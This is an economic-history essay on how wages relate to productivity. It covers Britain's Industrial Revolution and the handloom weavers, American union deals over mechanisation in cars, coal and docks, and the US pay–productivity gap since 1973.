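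The gains available to share were also small. Output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year in the sixty years before 1830. Textiles, metals and machine-making still employed only 13.4% of workers in 1851. Steam power added about 0.02 percentage points a year to growth between 1800 and 1830, and made its largest contribution in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, almost a hundred years after James Watt's patent.

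### More people and longer years

Population growth accelerated from 0.36% a year between 1700 and 1770 to 1.13% a year over the next half-century. In an economy that depended on a fixed area of farmland, each new worker added less output than the one before, which pushed wages down. Crafts calculates that, under earlier conditions, the extra population would have cut real wages by about 25% by 1820. Real wages instead rose by 12% between 1770 and 1820, which he considers a good outcome.

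Crafts and Mills (2021), in *Considering the counterfactual*, also attribute the slow growth of wages largely to sudden increases in population. They estimate that before 1760 real wages could hold steady only if the population grew by no more than 0.4% a year, and that afterwards the limit was 1.5%. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate English productivity from movements in wages and population since 1250. They reach the same conclusion about population and reject the idea that capital took most of the gains.

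The pause also disappears in Allen's simulation without population growth, so both sides agree that population growth held wages back. They disagree about how. For Allen, the larger workforce used up scarce capital and enriched its owners, while for Bouscasse and colleagues it lowered the value of an additional worker's output. If Bouscasse and colleagues are right, a more equal division of income between labour and capital would have helped workers much less than faster productivity growth, and the early Industrial Revolution is a poor precedent for the claim that how income is divided matters more than how much is produced.

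Records of yearly pay suggest a smaller pause in wage growth. Most estimates of yearly income multiply a day's wage by an assumed 250 working days. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, avoided this assumption by collecting 6,800 payments to English men hired by the year. They added the value of food, clothing and lodging to the cash. The resulting yearly incomes kept much closer to output per person than those in earlier work. The labour share fell below 60% during early industrialisation and then recovered to about 65%.

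Humphries and Weisdorf also divided yearly incomes by daily wages to estimate how many days a year people worked. The estimate rises from fewer than 150 in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution, so much of the rise in income probably came from working more days. Output per worker includes the same extra days, as Allen acknowledges, so both measures in his comparison overstate the gains per hour of work.

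These estimates depend on the strong assumptions that a standard basket of goods captures the value of board and lodging, and that men hired by the day earned about as much in a year as men hired for the whole year. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the resulting wage series. Using it would raise his estimate of the labour share still further.

### The handloom weavers

Average wages conceal what happened to people whose trades disappeared, and wage series for men leave out the first large group, women who spun wool and cotton at home. In *Technological Change, Marxist Contradictions and Institutional Revolutions*, Allen (2016) reports that their pay fell from 12 pence a day in 1770 to 5 pence by 1795, as spinning mills drove down the price of yarn. Most lived in the countryside, where they had no other paid work. Before the mills, a farm labourer and his wife in southern England could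 together earn about a fifth more than they needed for a respectable living. Afterwards they earned less than they needed.

As the mills multiplied, merchants needed far more weavers to turn the cheap yarn into cloth, and the trade grew until it employed about one man in ten. Weavers' average pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to a peak of 276 pence in 1805, according to the wage records that Crafts cites. By 1830, within the working life of someone who became a weaver at the peak, it was back to 75 pence.

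Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, traces the change in cotton weaving:

| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | none | 0% |
| 1806 | 184,000 | hundreds | 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% |

Weavers' pay collapsed long before their jobs disappeared. The number of weavers kept growing for about fifteen years after their pay peaked, then took another forty years to fall to 10,000. Weavers with looms at home could keep working for less, so they became poorer without becoming unemployed.

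Weavers' wages fell more steeply because merchants paid them what was left of the price of the cloth after the cost of yarn and the merchants' own expenses. During the boom, a standard piece of printing cloth sold for about 300 pence. Allen calculates that it would have sold for 245 pence if weavers had earned the same relative to building labourers as they did before the boom. An 18% fall in the price of cloth was therefore enough to wipe out the boom-time premium that had nearly doubled weavers' pay. Once power looms determined the price of cloth, they also determined the weaver's wage, just as the price of AI determines the wage of replaceable workers in Jackson and Kanik's model.

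The weavers' high pay also helped bring about the power loom, which replaced them. The first commercially successful model, which William Horrocks patented in 1802, passed the thread across the cloth about 35 times a minute, averaged over the working day, while a good hand weaver managed 65. It could still compete because factories ran for 12 to 14 hours a day and employed women at lower wages, and because a new machine for preparing the yarn let one woman mind two looms. Allen estimates that at the weavers' earlier rates of pay, a loom would have had to run at about 70 passes a minute to break even, which inventors achieved only around 1820. Evidence from Ulster's linen industry supports his argument. Wages there were low, and manufacturers kept using handlooms until the famine of the 1840s and emigration made labour scarce.

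Other workers did better over the same years. The real earnings of building labourers in Lancashire doubled by 1850, and by 1840 labourers earned about three times as much as handloom weavers. The number of lower-middle-class families, such as those of shopkeepers and clerks, also grew, from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846, as Crafts notes. But few middle-aged weavers could move into such work.

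In his 2016 paper, Allen attributes the slow growth of average wages partly to the destruction of one hand trade after another, because displaced workers crowded into other jobs and held down pay there. The timing fits this explanation, since average wages began to rise in the 1840s, when the number of weavers collapsed. But it does not readily explain why building labourers' pay rose, since displaced men could easily enter that trade.

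Parliament did little for the weavers. It rejected a minimum wage for them in 1808 and again in the 1830s. A royal commission that ended in 1841 advised them to leave the trade and keep their children out of it.

### Machine-breaking and its suppression

Workers attacked machines in two waves. The first began in 1811 among the stocking-makers of Nottinghamshire, who claimed to follow a mythical leader called Ned Ludd. These Luddites smashed knitting frames that employers used to make cheap goods at low rates of pay. In Yorkshire, skilled cloth finishers broke the shearing frames that were replacing them, and in Lancashire crowds attacked mills with power looms. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813.

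Luddism did not protect weavers from the power loom. Britain had about 2,400 power looms when Luddites were tried at York in 1813, nearly six times as many by 1820, and 100,000 by 1832.

The second wave of machine-breaking began in Kent in 1830 and spread across southern and eastern England. Farm labourers burned hayricks, sent threatening letters signed "Captain Swing" and broke the threshing machines that had taken away their winter work. Crafts cites research by Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth that found the riots were a response to the spread of these machines. The authorities hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia. The Swing riots were more successful than Luddism, because many farmers in the south were slow to bring the machines back. That probably preserved some winter jobs, but farm labourers' real earnings rose only a little in the first half of the century.

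### Which reforms raised wages?

Politics changed a great deal while wages were recovering, but the timing rules out some reforms as causes of the recovery.

**The ban on unions.** The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made it a crime for workers to organise for higher pay or shorter hours. Parliament repealed them in 1824, and a year later it passed a new law that allowed unions to bargain over pay and hours but left strikers open to prosecution for "molestation" or "obstruction". In 1834 a court sentenced six farm labourers from Tolpuddle in Dorset to transportation for swearing an illegal oath when they formed a union. Repeal may have helped particular skilled trades, but the national figures show no break in how income was divided. On Crafts's figures, product wages grew by 11% in the 1820s and output per worker by 8%. But product wages had already outpaced output per worker between 1800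 and 1820, by 8% against 2%, while the ban was in force. The consumption wage rose by only 2% in the 1820s.

The Corn Laws had the most direct effect on workers' budgets. From 1815 they kept out foreign wheat until the British price was very high, and a later version used a sliding scale of duties. Parliament voted to repeal them in 1846. Some historians argue that high food prices, caused first by bad harvests and the Napoleonic Wars and then by the Corn Laws, explain why real wages stagnated.

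The data partly support them. Consumption and product wages rose by almost the same amount between 1770 and 1820, and the gap between them opened in the 1820s, when the Corn Laws were in force. In the 1840s, the decade of repeal, consumption wages rose by 17% and product wages by 18%, so consumer prices did not fall relative to the prices of British output. If cheaper food had been the main cause of the rise in consumption wages, they should have risen faster than product wages. In the 1850s they did, rising by 4% against 1% for product wages, which is consistent with a modest benefit from repeal.

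Allen's model reproduces the shift from stagnant to rising wages without any Corn Laws, and he concludes that the laws may have been incidental. This shows that investment could have been enough by itself to cause the shift, but not that expensive bread did no harm. A tax on imported food matters more in Crafts's account, where prices explain most of the shortfall, than in Allen's.

**The Factory Acts.** The Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills, limited the hours of older children and appointed inspectors to enforce the rules. The Act of 1847 limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day. These laws didn't cover weavers working at home, and they covered too few workers to raise the national average wage. They gave workers more free time, which weekly or yearly earnings don't measure. After the long rise in working days that Humphries and Weisdorf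 found, this was a gain even where pay didn't change.

Votes for workers can't have started the recovery in wages, which began in the 1840s, because working men in the towns gained the vote on a large scale only in 1867 and farm labourers in 1884. The Reform Act of 1832 extended the vote to more men with property but left out nearly all manual workers. It may have contributed to the recovery indirectly, since it gave seats to manufacturing towns whose members of parliament pressed for repeal of the Corn Laws.

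Workers' votes could have helped raise wages later in the century. Between 1860 and 1900 real wages grew by 1.61% a year and output per worker by 1.03%, and in the 1870s Parliament gave unions legal protection and allowed peaceful picketing. But cheap American grain arrived in the same decades, and millions of people emigrated, which made labour scarcer at home. Allen's model leaves out unions, elections and imported grain but still produces a long rise in wages after 1860, though it matches the division of income less accurately than it does for earlier years. Politics could therefore have had some effect, but the national wage series can't separate it from the effects of cheap food and emigration.

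## American unions that bargained over machines: cars, coal and docks

Between 1948 and 1960, American unions in car factories, coal mines and West Coast ports let employers bring in new machinery in exchange for money. Their contracts show how bargaining affects pay in more detail than Britain's national wage figures do, because employers and workers wrote down what each side gave up and what it cost.

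### General Motors and the Treaty of Detroit

In 1948 General Motors (GM) and the United Automobile Workers agreed on two automatic pay adjustments. A cost-of-living clause held the real wage steady by raising hourly pay when consumer prices rose and lowering it when they fell. An "annual improvement factor" raised the real wage by adding a few more cents an hour every year, as the workers' share of rising productivity.

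Two years later GM wanted a longer period without strikes. Widick (1950), a union writer, reported that the company had seen what a strike cost its rival Chrysler earlier that year. GM offered the union two packages. One largely copied Chrysler's settlement, including a pension of $100 a month at 65 for workers with 25 years' service. The other was worth 19 cents an hour in the first year and kept the cost-of-living clause, with an improvement factor of 4 cents a year. The union took the second package in a contract that ran until 1955, which *Fortune* magazine called the "Treaty of Detroit".

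Four cents was a raise of 2.5% for someone on $1.60 an hour and 2% for someone on $2, so the flat amount narrowed pay gaps inside the plants in percentage terms. The Detroit Free Press reported that the next contract set the factor at 6 cents or 2.5%, whichever was higher, so anyone on more than $2.40 an hour got the 2.5%. The raise didn't depend on GM's own results, so if the company's productivity grew faster than the factor allowed for, GM could keep the difference or cut its prices.

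Car workers did well. TIME's *Wages & Salaries* put the gain from the cost-of-living clause at 26 cents an hour after four years. FRED's *Wage and salary accruals per full-time equivalent employee*, which reproduces the official series, shows average pay in the motor industry rising 65%, from $3,382 in 1948 to $5,572 in 1955, while consumer prices rose about 11%. However, the average includes salaried staff, and 1955 was a boom year with plenty of overtime. American factories built about 3.9 million cars in 1948 and 7.9 million in 1955, and the industry employed more people in 1955 than in 1948.

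The union gave up influence over how GM ran its plants. According to *General Motors-United Auto Workers Landmark Contracts*, it had previously sought a voice in production and investment decisions, but the two contracts limited it to wages and benefits. GM could therefore install whatever machines it liked. In Germany, by contrast, elected works councils have legal rights over some workplace decisions. The promised raises were not permanent, because the contracts could be reopened. In 1953 the union persuaded GM to reopen the contract early and raise the factor to 5 cents. According to MotorCities, this precedent later helped employers when Chrysler reopened its contract in 1979 to cancel promised raises, and GM and Ford obtained similar relief.

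Most American workers had no such contract. The 1935 law that protected union organising left out farm and domestic workers, and many Black Americans worked in those jobs. Black workers in the car plants were covered by the same clauses as white colleagues in the same job, but few could get into the skilled trades, whose workers won an extra 10 cents an hour in 1953.

### Coal: a payment on every ton

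In March 1950 the United Mine Workers ended a strike by 370,000 soft-coal miners. Press' *Contract for U.S. Miners* (1950) reported that miners won a raise of 70 cents a day, and that employers' payments into the union's welfare and retirement fund rose from 20 to 30 cents a ton. In return, mine owners could mechanise freely. According to e-WV's *Mechanization Agreement*, the union had decided in the late 1940s to encourage machines to reorganise the industry, even though this would force weaker mines to close.

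The fund, created in 1946, paid pensions of $100 a month to miners who retired at 60 or later after 20 years' work. It also covered hospital care and death benefits. Because owners paid into it by the ton, machines could replace miners without reducing its income, as long as the industry dug as much coal as before.

For the miners who kept their jobs, pay rose much faster than prices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Bituminous Coal Mine Operators and United Mine Workers of America* (1973) lists raises between March 1950 and April 1959 that add up to $10.20 a day, on a basic rate of about $14. Consumer prices rose by a little over a fifth in that time.

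But most of the jobs disappeared. The bureau's figures imply about 129,000 production workers in 1961, roughly a third of the number who went on strike in 1950. Mining jobs had been falling since their peak of 657,000 in 1923, so the agreement sped up an existing decline. Car makers could raise output per worker and still hire, because Americans were buying twice as many cars. Coal was losing customers to other fuels, and output in 1970 was 5% below its 1947 peak. Without machines, the mines would probably have lost customers even faster, so some of these jobs would have disappeared anyway.

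Falling output also reduced the fund's income, and the trustees cut benefits for the people who most needed them:

- In 1954 they stopped the $30 a month that went to disabled miners.
- In 1960 they limited hospital care to miners who had worked within the past year.
- In 1961 they cut the pension from $100 to $75 a month.

The payment stayed at 40 cents a ton from 1952 to 1971, and inflation cut its value by about a third. To get a pension, a miner needed 20 years' work within the 30 years before he applied, so someone who lost his job in middle age could end up without one. A lawsuit forced the fund to ease its rules in 1973, a change the bureau expected to affect about 17,000 miners and widows. Black miners were especially exposed because many of them loaded coal by hand, the job the machines replaced.

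### Buying out the work rules on the West Coast docks

In the 1950s, dockers on the Pacific coast protected their jobs through work rules. A sling could carry no more than 2,100 pounds, and eight men usually worked in the hold at each hatch. Dockers sometimes had to unload a pallet on the quay and load it again before it could move on. Their union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, decided that it couldn't resist machines forever. *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979) describes the union's response as letting employers buy the dockers' "property rights" in these rules.

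The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), agreed that October, let employers change working methods, use labour-saving devices and stop hiring men they didn't need, but not speed up any individual's work. In exchange, employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. They could hold back up to $13,650 a day if the dockers stopped work in breach of the agreement.

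The fund allocated about $3 million a year to early retirement, cash payments on leaving and death benefits, and $2 million to guaranteed weekly pay. The guarantee applied only when the new methods reduced dockers' hours, not when trade fell. Trade grew, and average hours never dropped below the guaranteed 35 a week. In 1966 the fund paid 8,726 dockers $1,223 each from unused money.

FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* puts the industry's savings from the agreement at about $200 million over the contract, and Keesling cites an estimate of $120 million. On either estimate, the fund cost employers no more than a quarter of what they saved.

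Keesling's figures show what happened next. The money amounts are not adjusted for prices, which doubled between 1960 and 1977.

| Year | Cargo (million tons) | Dockers' hours (millions) | Tons per hour | Labour cost per hour | Labour cost per ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 19.9 | 23.8 | 0.84 | $4.13 | $4.94 |
| 1966 | 31.2 | 26.7 | 1.17 | $5.89 | $5.02 |
| 1970 | 39.5 | 19.7 | 2.01 | $6.94 | $3.46 |
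| 1977 | 56.5 | 12.0 | 4.70 | $15.53 | $3.31 |

For the first six years, dockers worked more hours because trade grew faster than productivity. Containers then spread, and hours fell by more than half between 1966 and 1977. Over the whole period, the cargo dockers moved per hour rose to 5.6 times its initial level, while the cost of an hour's work to employers rose by about 84% after inflation. Labour cost per ton fell by two thirds in real terms, so most of the gain went to shipping lines, their customers and the owners of the new equipment.

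The table somewhat overstates the ports' productivity because it leaves out the hours of inland warehouse workers, who now packed many of the containers. Dockers used to handle each box and sack themselves. In 1971 and 1972 they struck for 134 days, partly over who would pack containers. They won a guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week and a charge of $1 a ton on containers that other workers packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port.

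The 1960 deal left out anyone who was not already a fully registered docker. Casual workers, who took whatever shifts were left, got neither the pay guarantee nor the retirement money. Young people who might have become dockers lost the most hours of work and had no vote on the agreement. The next contract offered registered men over 62 with 25 years' service $13,000 to retire, less $83.33 for each month they stayed on. Much of the reduction in dock jobs therefore came through attrition rather than through layoffs, as it had in the coalfields.

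Later contracts on the same coast followed this pattern. In 2002 employers won more freedom to modernise, and the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Shippers Hail Right to Modernize, But Gain Offset by Richer Pensions* reported that the pension for a 35-year career would rise from $39,900 to $63,000 a year.

### Did unions narrow the gap?

These contracts covered a minority of workers, so their effect on the national distribution of pay is a separate question. Economists long couldn't answer it because representative surveys did not record union membership until 1973. *Unions and Inequality Over the Twentieth Century* (Farber, Herbst and colleagues, 2021) filled the gap with about 980,000 responses to opinion polls, mostly from Gallup, going back to 1936. When membership was at its mid-century peak, union households were much less educated than other households and more often non-white.

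Union households earned between 10% and 22% more than similar households without a union member, and this premium changed little as membership rose and fell. In a 2017 draft, Farber and colleagues found that the premium was larger for non-white households for most of the period. This is some evidence against the view that unions served only white men, but it applies only to Black workers who could get a union job.

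Unions may have organised where pay was already becoming more equal, so a union premium doesn't prove that they reduced inequality. The study therefore used two outside influences that raised membership: the 1935 law that gave unions legal protection, and the wartime War Labor Board. Farber and colleagues concluded that unions explain a significant share of the fall in inequality between the mid-1930s and the late 1940s.

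Unions' direct effect on average pay was modest. According to Bunk, a history website, union membership peaked at nearly 30% of workers in 1955. If 30% of workers earn 16% more, average pay is about 5% higher, equal to two or three years of 2% productivity growth. The effect on the median worker could be larger, because employers without a union may have raised pay to keep unions out, or smaller, if higher union wages raised prices or pushed other workers into crowded non-union jobs.

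In *Inequality and Institutions in 20th Century America*, Levy and Temin (2007) treat unions as one part of a larger system. They argue that the Treaty of Detroit, progressive taxes and a high minimum wage together spread the gains from growth, and that the reversal of these policies explains much of the inequality since 1980. They see trade and technology as working within that system.

There are several rival explanations for the post-war narrowing:

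Restrictive laws had kept immigration low since the 1920s, and few children were born in the Depression, so employers competed for scarce workers. This would have raised pay even without unions. But scarcity also makes strikes more effective, and a shortage that raises everyone's pay can't explain why union households earned more than their non-union neighbours.

Bunk describes two theories. In one, a growing supply of educated workers held down the pay of the most skilled. In the other, which it links to Piketty, the Second World War reduced the returns on capital. Both effects could have operated alongside unions.

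**Rapid growth.** Growth made raises affordable, and GM's doubling output is an example. It doesn't by itself decide who gets the raises.

Foreign cars made up less than 1% of American sales in 1955, so GM, Ford and Chrysler could all pay the same higher wage and add it to the price. Part of the car workers' gain therefore came from car buyers, many of whom earned less than the workers did.

The top federal income tax rate was 91% for most of the 1950s, which left executives little reason to press for higher salaries. This may explain pay restraint at the very top, but not why factory workers' pay rose faster than clerks' pay. Federal rates were also the same in every state, so they can't explain why inequality changed by different amounts in different states, one of the comparisons Farber and colleagues make.

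Timing is a more serious problem for explanations based on unions alone. Most of the narrowing in inequality came before 1950, so the Treaty of Detroit can at best have preserved it. The unionised share of workers began to fall after 1955, yet typical pay kept up with productivity until about 1973. Unions probably narrowed inequality, but tight labour markets and fast growth seem to have kept it lower for years after that decline began.

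### The East and Gulf Coast ports, 2024–25

East Coast dockers belong to a separate union, the International Longshoremen's Association. A month after the West Coast deal of 1960, arbitrators in New York ordered shipping lines to pay up to $1 a ton on containers that outsiders had packed or unpacked. Unlike the fixed sum that West Coast dockers had accepted for giving up their work rules, this payment grew with the traffic, and it still exists. Under the current contract, six charges on this cargo add up to $5.60 a ton and pay for annual bonuses, health care and other benefits.

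In October 2024 the union struck for three days, its first coastwide strike since 1977. President-elect Donald Trump backed its opposition to automation, and the union settled with the employers' group, USMX, in January 2025. Their *Master Contract* runs until September 2030 and raises the top basic rate from $39 to $63 an hour, or 62%. New dockers start at $27, or $30 from October 2026, and need four qualifying years to reach the top rate.

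The contract bans fully automated terminals, defined as "devoid of human interaction", and remotely operated cranes for unloading ships. Employers who want other new technology must first agree on staffing with the union or go to arbitration. They may install more container-stacking cranes in the yard and have people operate them remotely, but each crane needs its own operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time.

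The union's president, Harold Daggett, overstated the deal when he called it "full protection against automation" in a statement from the International Longshoremen's Association. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* explains that at one New Jersey terminal, one person watching video feeds can handle several yard cranes. Labor Notes expected the deal to add a job for every such crane, including those already in place, but the final text keeps current staffing for existing cranes. The port of Virginia plans to add 36 cranes to its 116.

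Importers, exporters and their customers pay for the staffing rule. Suppose one person could run three yard cranes. The rule then adds two operators, who together cost $126 an hour at the 2029 rate before overtime and benefits. If the three cranes move 60 containers an hour, that is about $2 a container, too little for a shopper to notice. The larger loss is the traffic and investment that a more automated port might have attracted. Port operators argue that American ports are falling behind Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore (Fortune, 2025). An older report from the National Academies found that ship-side crews in this union's ports were two to three times as large as in most of the world, and that terminal operators had no savings to pass on to port users.

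The comparison with foreign ports doesn't isolate the effect of automation, because ports also differ in layout, opening hours and the traffic they handle. If automation would save a great deal, the union's choice gives up part of the gain the two sides could have shared, and a deal like the West Coast's, with a larger payment, would leave both dockers and shippers better off. But dockers who accept such a payment have to trust whoever runs the fund. Coal miners did so in 1950, and within eleven years their trustees had cut the pension by a quarter. East Coast dockers keep their jobs instead, at least until the contract ends in 2030.

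## Pay and productivity in the United States since 1973

For a quarter of a century after the Second World War, the pay of most American workers rose nearly as fast as productivity. The best-known chart of what followed is by the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank with close ties to unions. It sets both productivity and pay at 100 in early 1948. From the end of 1973 to the end of 2019, productivity rose by 77%, from 212 to 374, while pay rose by 26%, from 190 to 240. The gap has kept widening, with productivity at 425 and pay at 254 in the third quarter of 2026, according to *The widening productivity-pay gap*.

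EPI's *The Productivity–Pay Gap* (2026) measures productivity as the whole economy's output per hour worked, minus depreciation (the cost of replacing worn-out or obsolete buildings and machines). It measures pay as the average wage and benefits of production and nonsupervisory workers, who make up about four fifths of private-sector employees. It attributes the entire gap between the two to rising inequality among earners and between workers and owners. *Wages, Inequality, and the Roots of America’s Affordability Crisis*, from the American Federation of Teachers, estimates that the gap costs a full-time worker on the median wage almost $23,000 a year, assuming productivity would have grown just as fast if income had been divided differently.

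Other analysts who also start in the early 1970s get very different results. The conservative group American Compass calculated that wages had risen by only 1% in fifty years. In reply, Winship (2024) estimated in *Understanding Trends in Worker Pay over the Past 50 Years*, written for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, that the median hourly wage rose by 33% between 1973 and 2022, and by 40% with benefits. When he adjusted for output prices and counted only nonfarm businesses, the rise was 50%.

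### Rebuilding the chart one choice at a time

The table starts with the fastest-growing measure of productivity and changes one measurement choice in each row until it reaches the median wage. The first row comes from EPI's *Comparing productivity to typical worker pay reveals the extent of inequality*. The other rows are compounded from annual growth rates that Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens of EPI published in the International Productivity Monitor (2021).

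| Series | Rise, 1979–2019 | Points lost from the row above | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross output per hour, nonfarm businesses | 110% | | |
| Gross output per hour, whole economy | 86% | 24 | Government, farms and non-profits included |
| Net output per hour, whole economy | 72% | 14 | Depreciation subtracted |
| The same, in consumer prices | 60% | 12 | Consumer prices rose faster than output prices |
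| Mean compensation per hour | 48% | 12 | Labour's share fell |
| Median compensation per hour | 16% | 32 | Pay became more unequal |
| Median wage per hour | 15% | 1 | Benefits left out |

The gap between gross business productivity and median compensation is 94 points. Differences in coverage, depreciation and prices account for 50 of those points, not shifts of income from workers to owners or from the middle to the top.

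The choice of which sectors to count removes the largest part of the gap between pay and productivity. Statisticians estimate most government output from what it costs to produce, so they record almost no productivity growth there. Housing raises the whole-economy figure, because national output includes the rent that tenants pay and the rent that homeowners would pay for their own homes, and employees do little of the work behind either. Winship therefore leaves out both sectors and compares pay with productivity inside nonfarm businesses.

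Winship and EPI agree that depreciation should be subtracted from output, because a firm can't pay anyone with money it needs to replace equipment. They disagree about which prices to use when adjusting for inflation. Winship favors output prices for both pay and productivity, since he is asking whether employers pay workers for what they produce. EPI favors consumer prices for both, since it is asking how much workers' living standards could have risen.

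That leaves a gap of 44 points between net productivity and median compensation, of which 12 come from labour's falling share and 32 from the median falling behind the mean. Winship's main finding, that pay has kept up with productivity, is about mean compensation. In nonfarm businesses, net productivity had reached 4.1 times its 1948 level by 2022, and mean compensation had reached 3.9 times. By his own figures, median compensation rose only about half as much as net productivity after 1973. American Compass replied that he had been "harshly critical of our work" before making the same argument himself.

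The choice of consumer price index affects how much pay rose but barely affects the gap between pay and productivity, provided both are adjusted for inflation with the same index. EPI's *Productivity and pay indexes* (2025) uses a chained index, which allows for shoppers switching between goods as prices change. In the newer EPI data reported in *Median wage growth greater than zero, but still lags potential growth*, the median wage rose by 22% between 1979 and 2019 instead of 15%, and net productivity by 69% instead of 60%. In both versions, the median wage ended up 28% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with productivity.

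The ratio of productivity growth to pay growth is a less reliable measure. Axios' *Productivity is not the problem* (2019) reported that productivity grew 70.3% between 1979 and 2017 while typical pay grew 11.1%, a ratio of about six. EPI's current series gives 64% and 21% for the same years, a ratio of about three.

Using production workers instead of the median worker makes little difference, since Winship's versions of the two series end at the same place in 2022. Including benefits matters more if the comparison starts in 1973, because the median wage fell by about 0.5% a year between 1973 and 1979 while median compensation rose slightly. Researchers don't observe the median worker's benefits directly, so they multiply the median wage by the average ratio of compensation to wages. This overstates median compensation if higher earners get better benefits.

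The median for all workers also combines very different trends for women and men. Winship finds that median compensation among people aged 25 to 54 rose by 68% for women and 16% for men between 1973 and 2022.

### Why the median fell behind the mean

Winship's explanation is that the median worker's own productivity grew slowly. No one measures productivity person by person, so he relies on evidence about firms. A British study he cites ranked workers by their employer's productivity. Between 1996 and 2016, that productivity did not rise for the middle worker, but it rose by nearly half for the worker at the 90th percentile. Men also moved from manufacturing into services, where machines raise output more slowly. The evidence about firms is weaker than it looks, because a firm's productivity is measured as its sales minus what it buys from others, divided by its number of workers. A firm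 with few competitors can charge more, and so appear more productive without making anything better or faster.

He also argues that 1973 is a misleading starting point. He estimates that median compensation grew 21% more than productivity between 1929 and 1973 because of New Deal laws, unions, wartime controls and a custom of paying men enough to support a family. If median compensation had only matched productivity until 1973 and then reached its actual 2022 level, it would have risen by 72% after 1973 instead of 50%, and the gap would be about 40% smaller. But this calculation treats the division of income in 1929, when the richest Americans received an unusually large share, as normal. Someone who thinks the unions of the 1940s corrected an unfair division would see the 21% as a gain that workers later lost.

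Median pay also did better when jobs were plentiful. According to EPI's *Median wages kept pace with productivity during high-pressure labor markets*, the median wage and productivity both grew by 1.7% a year in 1996–2002 and 2014–2024. In the other years after 1979, the median wage did not grow, while productivity grew by 1.2% a year. DeLong (2026), in *When Median Take-Home Pay Packets Only Rise Once a Generation*, quotes the economist Ernie Tedeschi, who dates the good periods for median pay to 1961–72, 1996–2000 and 2015–22, all near full employment.

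EPI chose its periods after seeing the results, and productivity also grew quickly in the late 1990s, so employment may not fully explain the pattern. The pattern also depends on the series used. Mishel and Bivens find that between 1995 and 2000 median compensation grew by 1.09% a year and net productivity, measured in output prices, by 2.13%, a gap almost as wide as in the previous sixteen years.

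### Does faster productivity growth still raise median pay?

Pay and productivity can drift apart even if each still moves when the other does. Jacob Greenspon, Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers, writing in the International Productivity Monitor, compare pay to the water in a bucket and productivity growth to the hose filling it. Pay may lag because productivity gains don't reach workers, as when the hose leaks, or because something else is holding pay down, as when the bucket has a hole. Faster productivity growth may do nothing in the first case, but it helps in the second.

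Stansbury and Summers (2018), in *Productivity and Pay*, set out to tell which it was by estimating an equation from annual American data:

**growth in pay = a + b × growth in productivity + effect of unemployment**

An extra percentage point of productivity growth brings an extra point of pay growth if *b* is 1, and no extra pay growth if *b* is 0. The regression uses three-year averages because firms adjust pay slowly. It includes unemployment because high unemployment weakens workers' bargaining position and can also change measured productivity if firms lay off their least productive workers. The constant *a* captures anything that lowers pay growth by the same amount each year.

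For 1973–2016, the estimates of *b* for median and mean compensation in *Productivity and Pay* lie between 0.7 and 1. Greenspon and colleagues extended the data to 2019 and found lower values, shown here with pay adjusted for the prices that consumers pay:

| Pay series | *b*, 1973–2019 | *b*, 1997–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean compensation, all workers | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Median compensation | 0.68 | 0.33 |
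| Production and nonsupervisory workers | 0.49 | 0.05 |

Since the late 1990s, the link between pay and productivity has weakened more for typical workers than for the average worker. The estimate of 0.33 is based on twenty observations and has a standard error of 0.20, so the true value could be close to zero or about 0.7. Part of the weakening may come from growing error in estimating the median worker's benefits. EPI argued that small changes in how the original paper handles unemployment substantially weaken some of its results.

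Suppose net productivity had grown one percentage point a year faster from 1979 to 2019. Median compensation would have risen by 52% with *b* at 0.68, or by 33% with *b* at 0.33, instead of the actual 16%. If productivity had grown at its actual rate and median compensation had kept up with it, the rise would have been 60%. On the higher estimate of *b*, the extra point of growth would therefore have helped the median worker nearly as much as preventing any rise in inequality over those forty years. Both are very large changes, and the extra point would have nearly doubled the actual rate of productivity growth.

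The test measures the average effect of whatever raised productivity in those years, including new products, better management and recoveries from recession. It can't show whether every kind of productivity growth raises median pay. A technology that took over the median worker's tasks could raise productivity and lower median pay, which the estimate of *b* would not predict.

Stansbury and Summers also checked whether the gap between pay and productivity widened faster when productivity grew faster, as it should if technology were the cause. They found little sign of this, either in labour's share or in the ratio of mean to median pay. This is evidence against theories in which large technical advances drove the gap, but much weaker evidence against "so-so" automation, which adds too little to productivity to produce such a pattern.

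### Why labour's share fell

The size of the fall in labour's share depends on the measure. The Conversable Economist blog post *Declining Labor Share* (2024) reports that labour's share of output settled at around 57% in the last fifteen years or so, down from 64% earlier. It had also dropped in the early 1980s and early 1990s, but recovered each time. *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis, 2024) found that labour's share of US income in 2022 was the lowest since the Great Depression.

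*Actually, the Labor Share Has Not Been Declining* (2024), from the left-leaning Center for Economic and Policy Research, estimates that labour received 67.7% of corporations' net output in 1947 and 67.8% in 2023. This measure leaves out depreciation, housing and the self-employed, whose income doesn't divide cleanly into wages and profit. But similar shares in 1947 and 2023 don't rule out a fall in between. Mishel and Bivens, who count only the corporate income divided between workers and owners, find that labour's share fell from 82.4% in 2000 to 75.5% in 2016. The evidence for a decline since 2000 is much stronger than for one since the 1940s.

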